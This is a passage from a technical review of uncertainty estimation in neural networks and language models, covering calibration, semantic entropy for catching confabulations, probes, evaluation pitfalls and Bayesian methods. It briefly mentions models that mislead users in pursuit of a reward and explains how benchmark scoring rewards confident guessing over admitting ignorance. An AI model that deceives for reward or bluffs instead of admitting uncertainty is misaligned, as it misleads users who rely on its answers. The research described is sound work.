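Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, give the example of a model that uses a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Some houses with the same price and floor area sell in that time and others don't, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for that model. Adding the location as an input would remove much of it. Once a developer has fixed the model and the data source, they can determine in practice what would reduce the uncertainty.

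| What would reduce the uncertainty | Example | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More labels from the same source | A breed of cow that is rare in the photographs | Label more photographs |
| Labels from another source | Cows on beaches | Collect data elsewhere |
| A wider class of models | A curved boundary and a straight-line classifier | Change the model |
| More information about this input | The location of the house | Add a measurement or ask a person |
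| Nothing available | The toss of a fair coin | Choose the action with the lowest expected loss |

A developer cannot tell from one number for epistemic uncertainty which row applies. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend keeping "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough labels but stating what each estimate is for. They cite a benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. The aleatoric estimates detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as the epistemic ones. These results are evidence against the estimators in use, but leave open whether a better estimator could separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) also consider two categories too few for language-model agents that talk with users.

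Other researchers change how a model represents ignorance. Manchingal's random-set network assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. If it puts all its belief in the set "cat or dog", the probability of "cat" can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it puts a belief of 0.5 in each animal, the probability of "cat" is exactly 0.5. A single probability of 0.5 would not distinguish these two states.

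### Calibrating both parts

Heiss and colleagues keep the split, though they call it a theoretical abstraction, and correct both parts together. They compare the two kinds of uncertainty to consulting several doctors, who may all be too unsure to make a diagnosis or may all be sure but contradict one another. Averaging the doctors' opinions would hide which of these was the case.

Temperature scaling applied to the averaged prediction has the same limitation, because it raises or lowers all uncertainty at once. Their method, JUCAL, takes the scores f_m(x) of each network m before the softmax, and their average f̄(x), and replaces them with

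[ (1 − c₂) f̄(x) + c₂ f_m(x) ] / c₁

It then applies the softmax to each network's new scores and averages the results. Raising c₁ makes every network less confident, and raising c₂ increases the disagreement between networks. A search finds the pair that maximises the likelihood of the labels in a held-out set.

For example, if two networks have score gaps of 3 and 1 in favour of "dog", their average probability for "dog" is 0.84. With c₂ = 2, the gaps become 4 and 0, and the average falls to 0.74. If both gaps were 2, the average would stay at 0.88. c₂ therefore lowers confidence only where the networks disagree.

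Heiss and colleagues, who describe their work as preliminary, report that JUCAL reduced the average negative log-likelihood on six text-classification tasks by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. Five networks with JUCAL could outperform up to 50 with temperature scaling. JUCAL also needs some disagreement among the networks. In the beach example, setting c₂ to 3 would lower the average probability of "camel" only from 0.98 to 0.97.

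### The safety argument without a clean split

The 2017 argument about self-driving cars relied on the claim that epistemic uncertainty measures how unfamiliar an input is. After these objections, anyone making that claim has to specify which quantity they mean by epistemic uncertainty. High mutual information is still a useful warning because it shows that the predictions of networks fitted to the same data differ, though the difference may come from their starting weights. Low mutual information is poor evidence that an input is safe, because the networks may all make the same mistake or the same uncertain prediction.

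Referring cases to a person has never required splitting uncertainty in two. Band and colleagues used total uncertainty, so their results hold whatever the two parts measure. Passing probabilities from a car's perception layer to its planner does not require the split either. BALD and EPIG can be judged by how many labels they save, without treating their scores as measures of a model's ignorance.

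The decision-theoretic definition fills one gap in the argument by accounting for whether a safer action exists. A car that can neither stop nor hand over control has a high expected loss even if its uncertainty about the road is modest. But the car computes that loss from its own beliefs, so if its networks are 98% sure of something false, the loss looks small.

Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on testing models against outside data and warn that uncertainty alone does not show whether a model can be trusted. The test data also have to come from the right place. In Young's example, a model that predicts 50/50 at location B is perfectly calibrated, so it would pass a calibration check even though one label from B would give the answer.

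## Semantic entropy for language models, 2023–2026

The standard formula for splitting uncertainty needs a fixed list of possible answers and several networks to compare. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, answer in free text, and training several of them to form an ensemble takes more computation than most research groups have.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one at random. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the answers vary more, while at a low temperature the program nearly always picks the most likely token. Asking the same question ten times can therefore produce several different answers, some of them false. From 2023 the Oxford group used this variation to measure uncertainty.

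### Why the older tools did not transfer

MC dropout and deep ensembles work without modification on networks that classify text. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explained that free-form generated text is harder because two different sentences can mean the same thing, whereas classes are mutually exclusive. A model that might write either "The capital of France is Paris" or "France's capital is Paris" is uncertain only about the wording, yet ordinary predictive entropy counts the two sentences as different answers.

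An answer's probability also depends on its length, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has probability 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, but Kuhn and colleagues noted that this length normalisation has little theoretical justification. Calibration is also hard to check, because the probability of a correct answer is the sum over every possible way of wording it. Kuhn and colleagues therefore used the AUROC, which only requires ranking answers by uncertainty.

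Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar tested models with up to 30 billion weights, and judged models of that size too large for efficient approximate Bayesian inference. They thought an ensemble would probably do better than their method, but that training several large models would often be too expensive. Their method instead takes all its samples from one unmodified model.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is entropy computed over the meanings of several sampled answers instead of over their wordings. The program samples answers to a question x, sorts them into groups c that share a meaning, adds up the probabilities of the answers s in each group, and computes the entropy of the result:

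p(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} p(s | x)

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy of the three wordings is 0.94 nats. The first two answers mean the same thing and belong in one group, so the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1 and the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats.

Some companies don't release the probabilities of their models' tokens. For these cases Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, introduced a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each group. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the calculation is

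−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

| Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- |
| One group of 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers are spread, which is related to, but not the same as, the chance that the most common answer is wrong. Ten answers split 5–5 between two meanings have lower entropy than ten split 7–2–1 among three, although someone who always takes the most common answer would have more reason to trust it in the second case.

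The program treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. "On 1 October 1998" entails "in 1998", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two go into separate groups. Kuhn and colleagues tested entailment with DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The program puts the question before each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. It compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers with the same meaning require nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. On 300 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, DeBERTa's judgements were 92.7% accurate for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

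In the experiments, Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT model generated ten sampled answers to each of about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA. The TriviaQA questions are trivia questions with no supporting text, while the CoQA questions are about a paragraph supplied to the model.

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Distinct meanings when the answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
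| Distinct meanings when the answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy for finding errors | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, counting the distinct meanings among the answers worked nearly as well as computing the entropy. Semantic entropy detected errors best at a temperature of 0.5, since higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate.

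Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy by averaging −log p(c | x) over the groups. If each group counts once, groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the rare meaning has as much influence as the common one. The *Nature* version weights each group by its probability. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), OATML's blog post about the article, reports that this gave much better results. The researchers had also fixed software bugs that made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

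### The *Nature* experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from three families: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The models answered 400 test questions from each of five collections: TriviaQA, Wikipedia questions (SQuAD), life-science questions (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary-school mathematics (SVAMP). They withheld the passages that come with some of these questions because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages.

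For each question they drew ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy and one at temperature 0.1 to serve as the model's answer. GPT-3.5 judged entailment, and GPT-4 compared the model's answer with the reference answer. They checked both models' judgements against human judgements. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

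| Method | What it uses | Labelled examples | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers grouped by meaning | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its answer is true, after it has read the sampled alternatives | Up to 20 in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Probabilities of the sampled wordings | None | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier on the model's internal activations | 400 | 0.687 |

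Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Embedding regression performed worse when it was trained on questions from a different collection than the test questions. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues had proposed in 2022, improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive in very capable models.

They also tested selective prediction, where the system refuses the questions with the highest uncertainty. The area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC) is the system's accuracy on the remaining questions, averaged over all refusal rates. Semantic entropy had a higher AURAC than the baselines on average. Unlike the AUROC, the AURAC also rises when the model is more accurate.

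### Checking a biography claim by claim

Two generated biographies of the same person may include different facts, so resampling a whole biography mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about which facts to include. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had little other coverage online. GPT-4 split the text into 150 factual claims, and the researchers checked the claims by hand and found that 45 were false.

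For each claim, the program prompts a language model to write six questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answers each question three times, and the program computes the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy over the six questions. For example, if the claim is that a woman was born in Lyon, and the new answers to "Where was she born?" are Lyon, Lyon and Paris, the groups have sizes 3 and 1 and the entropy for that question is 0.56.

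If the other five questions don't address the main point of the claim and get consistent answers, the average falls to 0.09. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that the procedure's main source of error was the difficulty of writing well-aimed questions. They also set the entropy to its maximum when more than half the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

Semantic entropy had substantially higher AUROC and AURAC than the two baselines, a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) gave slightly better accuracy once the system refused more than 20% of the claims. The test set is small, and one model wrote all the text. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 18 new answers for each claim and about seven claims in each biography.

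### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they can change when the user asks again. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRASG12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRASG12D. Ten answers split 7 to 3 between the two would have a semantic entropy of 0.61 nats.

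If a model has learned a common misconception, however, all ten answers may repeat it, giving an entropy of 0. The researchers also excluded systematic errors of reasoning and cases where a model misleads the user in pursuit of a reward. They regard these as different mechanisms that need different remedies, although the user sees a false answer in every case. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad confidently and systematically.

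The share of errors that semantic entropy can catch depends on how many are confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues argued that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed embedding regression, which can learn to spot any kind of error. The argument is suggestive but weak, because a simple classifier like this, trained on 400 questions, may miss many consistent errors that a better one would find. A direct count would require people to sort wrong answers by whether they recur when the question is repeated.

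### Reading the entropy from inside the model

OATML reports that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once, and found that about five samples are enough. Gal responded to this objection in another University of Oxford announcement, arguing that answers are easy to get and reliability is the bottleneck, so the extra computation is a minor drawback where reliability matters.

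Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, looked for a way to estimate semantic entropy without sampling extra answers. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The OATML researchers computed semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of training questions, labelled each question "high" or "low", and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the label from one hidden state. At test time the probe needs only one answer, or none if it uses the hidden state of the question's last token. In that case, a system could decline the question before the model writes anything.

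The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set. The highest values were partly due to one question set containing many yes–no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising the question type.

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the probe tracked semantic entropy rather than an unrelated feature of the questions. They gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

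Kossen and colleagues compared semantic entropy probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct, to see which better detected wrong answers. The two performed about equally well on familiar question sets. On a question set left out of training, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC, with average gains of 0.02 to 0.11 across six combinations of model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than the truth of its answer, which depends on the outside world. Sampling-based methods, including semantic entropy, still found more errors than either kind of probe.

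### Examination questions in women's health

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, tested the method on questions from the membership examinations of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so they are unlikely to be in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024). The journal version, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (2025), reports results on 1,670 questions. Kossen, Lin Li and Gal from OATML were co-authors.

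GPT-4o answered about half the questions correctly. Semantic entropy detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens in an answer were. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.2, semantic entropy's AUROC fell to 0.71, since less varied answers contain less information. The study did not compare semantic entropy with P(True) or with probes.

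Three specialists also checked the answers to 105 questions. Against their judgements, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 and perplexity had 0.57. This gap probably overstates the advantage of semantic entropy, because the two scores were tested on different answers. Perplexity was tested on the single response with the lowest perplexity, while semantic entropy was tested on the meaning shared by the largest group of responses. The study counted a tie for largest group as wrong. A tie requires at least two groups, so this rule automatically marked some high-entropy answers as errors.

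When all ten responses fell into one group, the specialists accepted 90% of the largest-group answers. With two groups, they accepted only 11% of these answers, but 37% of the lowest-perplexity responses to the same questions. The 0.76 figure is therefore a better guide to what a clinic could expect, though it comes from examination questions rather than patients' records.

The specialists found the grouping fully correct for only 30% of the questions. This standard is strict, since one misplaced response among ten counts as a failure, but the result is still far below the accuracy of over 90% for individual judgements in 2023. If the entailment model splits answers that mean the same thing, the entropy is too high and the system refuses a good answer. If it merges answers that differ, as it might with two drug targets that differ by one letter, the entropy is too low and the system accepts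 a wrong answer. OATML reported one such merger, where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about encephalitis. The group advises users to check examples from their own field before relying on the method.

### How to decide whether an answer was wrong

Every AUROC for error detection depends on which answers were judged to be errors. Many studies, including the one by Kuhn and colleagues, used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer. They counted an answer as correct if the score exceeded 0.3.

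ROUGE-L can mark a wrong answer correct and a correct answer wrong. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is not Paris" shares one of its four words with the reference and scores 0.4, which counts as correct. "The capital city of France is of course Paris" shares one of nine words and scores 0.2, which counts as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with a language model acting as judge. On 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two disagreed, the language model's verdicts were much closer to those of human annotators.

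The study then rescored several detectors on three question sets. These are average AUROCs for two small models.

| Detector | Llama 3.1: ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1: judge | Mistral: ROUGE-L | Mistral: judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Eigenscore, which compares the hidden states of several answers, beat semantic entropy under ROUGE-L but did worse than it under the judge. Better scoring therefore strengthened the case for semantic entropy over its rivals, even though it lowered semantic entropy's own figure on Mistral. The study's headline figure, a fall of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity on one question set, where the AUROC went from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is relative to the lower value, and the fall is 31% relative to the starting value.

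Using a language model as judge doesn't settle the matter, because its verdicts vary with the prompt, the model and the random draw. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, showed how random mistakes in the verdicts affect a detector. If each verdict is wrong with probability p, the measured AUROC becomes

AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

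If a judge mislabels answers at random with probability p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.79 would appear as 0.73. Such random errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5, but a judge that is systematically wrong about certain kinds of answer can favour one detector over another. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC could reach 0.04, and averaging over four judges roughly halved it.

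They also measured how much a researcher could raise a method's reported performance by choosing the scoring rule that most favours it. The table gives the share of tests in which each method ranked in the top three of fourteen.

| Method | Average of several judges | Most flattering rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy with length normalisation | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.31 | 0.56 |
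| P(True) | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Semantic entropy without length normalisation | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity | 0.13 | 0.44 |

Semantic entropy with length normalisation, as in the *Nature* method, was the strongest of the fourteen methods when the judges were averaged. Without length normalisation, it did worse than answer length alone. *The Illusion of Progress* likewise found that the mean and standard deviation of answer length could match or beat more elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy.

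Answer length may work as a detector because of the questions in these tests. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that most reference answers are only one or two words long, so a long answer may often be a sign that the model cannot name the answer and is writing around it. In the women's health study, GPT-4o was right on 88% of questions with very short answers and 36% of those with long ones. Length probably would not work as well on tasks where a good answer has to be long. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend adding tasks such as programming, where a program can check the answer exactly. Any new detector should at least perform better than answer length.

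### Ambiguous questions and newer models

Semantic entropy can also be high when the model knows the facts but the question is ambiguous. Someone who asks in which year France hosted the World Cup might mean men's football (1998), women's football (2019) or rugby (2023). If ten answers split 5–3–2 among these years, the semantic entropy is 1.03, higher than in the 7–2–1 example, though each answer is right for one of the tournaments. A system that refuses at high entropy would decline to answer, when it would be more useful to ask which tournament the user means.

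Benchmarks can hide this fault. If the reference answer lists only 1998, the scoring marks the other two years as errors, and the high entropy looks like a successful detection. Withholding the passages may have had a similar effect in the *Nature* experiments, since a question written about a particular passage can be unclear without it. Unclear questions and missing knowledge would then both raise the entropy, and the AUROC would not distinguish between them.

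There is less evidence for newer models. The AUROCs above come from models released by 2024, the newest being GPT-4o. Drawing ten samples would take more compute with a system that reasons at length before it answers. If newer models also make fewer arbitrary mistakes, a larger share of their remaining errors would be consistent ones that semantic entropy misses.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) addresses that gap by combining semantic entropy with a probe trained to predict whether the answer is correct. A small classifier turns the two scores into a single risk estimate, which the system uses to decide when to refuse. In principle, the probe can catch an error that the model repeats every time, if similar errors appeared in the probe's training examples. However, Kossen and colleagues found that probes trained on correctness transferred less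 well to new kinds of question than probes trained to predict semantic entropy.

### Whether semantic entropy is epistemic

Under the standard formula, semantic entropy contains no epistemic uncertainty. It uses a single network with fixed weights, so the mutual information is zero and all the entropy is aleatoric. Ielanskyi and colleagues classify it this way, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) calls it "aleatoric semantic uncertainty". Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, but they attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge.

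That description makes sense if epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty that more information would reduce. The capital of France is not random, so when a model's answers to a clear factual question vary in meaning, the variation comes from the model. Kossen and colleagues measured such a reduction directly when they added passages to the prompt and left the weights unchanged. In Bickford Smith and colleagues' terms, this is a fall in the uncertainty of a prediction after learning something new, and it requires no posterior.

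High semantic entropy does not indicate ignorance when a question has several right answers. A request to name a French city produces high semantic entropy even if the model knows many French cities, and more knowledge would not reduce it. Changing the sampling temperature also changes semantic entropy without changing what the model has learned.

A single model's samples also can't show what a differently trained model would have answered. Suppose one language model always gives 1947 as the date of an event and another, trained on the same texts, always gives 1949. Each has a semantic entropy of 0. Pooling their answers gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it mutual information, which shows that the texts did not determine the date. Kuhn and colleagues suggested extending their method to mutual information over meanings, which would need several models or a posterior over at least some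 of the weights.

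## Other ways to make language models report their limits, 2022–2026

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model repeats in every sample. Kuhn and colleagues suggested addressing this with a posterior over some of the weights, which would continue Gal's early work most directly. Several groups have built such posteriors. Others have instead used the model's own statements of confidence, its internal activations, or rewards for declining to answer.

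### Posteriors over fine-tuned weights

Developers adapt a pretrained language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and learns only a correction:

W′ = W + BA

The correction to a weight matrix W is the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction contains 65,536. Approximate Bayesian inference is far more practical with the smaller number of weights.

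Laplace-LoRA fits a normal distribution around the trained LoRA matrices A and B. It sets the variance from the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. High curvature means the data determine the weights closely, so the variance is small. Edeling and Coveney (2026) write in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* that ordinary LoRA often makes a model overconfident, and that Laplace-LoRA improves its calibration and gives the correct answers a higher likelihood.

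This is Bayesian deep learning in the original sense, but the posterior covers only what the model learned in fine-tuning. Every sampled model shares W, which holds most of what the model learned in pretraining. If W produces the wrong date for an event and the fine-tuning examples are unrelated to that date, there is no particular reason to expect the sampled models to give different dates.

Osband, who had objected to fixed dropout rates, found another way to get varying predictions from one network. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), he and his colleagues add a random index z to the input, so that the output f(x, z) varies with z where the model is unsure. A small add-on network, the epinet, produces this variation from the features of a large pretrained network. They evaluated it on joint predictions for several inputs, which can reveal differences that single predictions miss. For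 example, a fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed both have a 0.5 probability of heads on one toss, but the probability of two heads in two tosses is 0.25 for the first and 0.5 for the second. They reported that an epinet could outperform ensembles of hundreds of networks with far less computation, and noted that it does not fit the usual framework of Bayesian neural networks.

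### Correcting the last layer's uncertainty

A Bayesian last layer needs even less computation. The earlier layers turn an input x into a vector of features φ(x), and the last layer combines these linearly. If the last layer's weights have a standard normal prior, the epistemic variance has an exact formula:

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ ( ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I )⁻¹ φ(x)

Φ holds the features of the training examples, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026), Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, including Gal, argue that this variance is too small because it ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers. A fuller calculation would use the gradient of the output with respect to every weight, but that takes too much computation in a large network.

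Their method uses the training data to fit a matrix C that predicts the earlier layers' gradients from the last-layer features. The variance becomes

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ ( ΦᵀΦ/σ² + (I + CᵀC)⁻¹ )⁻¹ φ(x)

This correction has the same effect as a wider prior on the last layer's weights, and it never lowers the variance. Suppose there is one feature, σ² is 1 and CᵀC is 3. After one training example with φ = 1, the variance at an input with φ = 2 is 4/2 = 2 without the correction and 4/1.25 = 3.2 with it. After 100 such examples, both are about 0.04. The correction therefore matters mainly where data are scarce.

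It does not remove feature collapse, because the corrected variance still depends on x only through φ(x).

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-10, using SVHN and CIFAR-100 as OOD images. Lower is better in the first two columns.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.58 | 0.046 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
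| Corrected last layer | 0.56 | 0.029 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.47 | 0.030 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| MC dropout | 0.31 | 0.013 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The correction improved the last layer on every measure, but MC dropout, which trains the network differently, did better on three of the four. The correction helped more in a task where an agent had to find a rare, highly rewarded action by trial and error. In the hardest version, the corrected layer cut the reward lost to poor choices by about 60%. The main experiments did not include a language model.

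Researchers disagree about how much last-layer methods leave out. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists as a limitation of all such methods that they neglect uncertainty in the features. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compared last-layer and whole-network approximations in theory and found no regime where restricting the approximation to the last layer made the model fit worse. That analysis assumes randomly initialised networks and measures fit, so it does not contradict Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' proof about variance.

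Methods that estimate curvature or fit C also need training data, which users of a language model usually lack. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) raise this objection in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* and derive a simpler estimate based on the gradient of the prediction.

### A posterior in a few directions

Edeling and Coveney's preprint of October 2026 treats the whole network as uncertain, but only along the few directions in weight space where the curvature is highest. The posterior variance in direction j is

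σ_j² = 1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²)

where λ_j is the curvature of the average loss, σ₀² is the prior variance and β is the weight given to the data. Bayes' rule sets β to N/σ² for N training examples. Edeling and Coveney leave out N and use 1/σ², which in effect counts the whole data set as one average example. Wenzel and colleagues had improved predictions by doing the opposite, counting each example several times.

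On a one-dimensional curve with 50 training points, two directions were enough for 90% intervals to cover 90% of held-out points, while the standard weighting needed 31. With 1,000 training points, the numbers were 2 and 43. For a network with about a million weights, trained to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients, three directions gave the target coverage, while the standard weighting covered about 60% of held-out mixtures with 50 directions.

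The new weighting gives the same variance however often the training examples are duplicated, as dropout with a fixed rate does. If λ_j, σ² and σ₀² are all 1, the standard variance falls from 0.001 at 1,000 examples to 0.0001 at 10,000, while the new variance stays at 0.5. Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that a Bayesian posterior should contract with more data, but argue that it contracts too much for a method that keeps only a few directions.

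Coverage is also a doubtful test of weight uncertainty. The test counted how many noisy measurements fell inside intervals made by passing sampled weights through the network, apparently without adding measurement noise. A correct interval for the underlying curve can be much narrower than the scatter of the measurements, so the standard weighting's poor coverage may be partly due to the test.

Their largest model, which writes molecules as strings of characters, had 1.6 million weights. Without sampled weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid molecules. With the new weighting, this fell to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three. They describe this as a test of sensitivity and did not expect it to improve predictions. They leave fine-tuned language models to future work. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, notes that nobody has yet shown the method detecting a chatbot's hallucinations.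 The smallest models in the *Nature* study of semantic entropy had over 4,000 times as many weights as the molecule generator.

### The case for Bayesian methods at scale

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and 23 colleagues, including Tim Rudner, formerly of the Oxford group, defend the approach in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2024). They argue that the field focuses on accuracy in supervised tasks with large image and language data sets, and neglects uncertainty, active learning, continual learning and scientific data. They acknowledge obstacles and propose combining Bayesian methods with large pretrained models.

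Their case is strongest when one system has to do several of these things. A posterior can give uncertainty estimates, help choose examples for labelling, and serve as the prior for the next batch of data. A laboratory that fine-tunes a language model on a few hundred measurements has little data for the new task, even if the model was pretrained on a great deal of text. OATML's BAL-PM method for choosing preference labels is a partial example.

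Repeated updating is harder in practice than this suggests. In *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, Melo, Abate and Gal of OATML argue that approximation errors compound when each approximate posterior becomes the next prior. The argument for using one posterior for many purposes therefore depends on a better approximation than any single prediction needs.

### Stated confidence

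A user can also ask a language model how sure it is. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These predictions partly generalised to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. Neither method uses a posterior over weights.

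The evidence from newer models is less encouraging, though much of it is informal. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Semantic entropy would have flagged these answers, since three different meanings in three samples give the maximum entropy, 1.10 nats. The model also counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, in all ten trials. These answers varied less, although all were wrong. Single questions like these show that an instruction to answer only when sure can fail, but they do not measure how often stated confidence matches accuracy.

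### Rewards for declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues, who mostly work at OpenAI, trace such errors to training and testing. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that a model will give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

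Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40. The second guesses and gets 4 right, so it scores 64 to the first model's 60 but gives 36 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost three points, the second model would score 64 − 108 = −44. A guess with probability p of being right would then earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. The penalty sets how confident a model must be for answering to raise its expected score, much as the harms of the two errors set the threshold for the eye clinic.

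Kalai and colleagues argue that more hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing, and they want the scoring of those benchmarks changed. Some training methods already use a different reward. TruthRL, presented at a conference in 2026, scores correct answers, wrong answers and refusals differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats declining to answer as a policy that a model can learn. Developers can adopt such rewards before the benchmarks change, but the resulting model may still rank below one that guesses.

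None of this requires Bayesian deep learning, but the model needs some internal signal that separates what it knows from what it does not. Without one, it can learn from the reward only how often to refuse, or which kinds of question to refuse.

### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

Refusing to answer an unclear question is a poor response, because the user could clarify it. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues at POSTECH in South Korea try to separate the two causes of uncertainty when a language model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. They presented the method at the ACL conference in July 2026.

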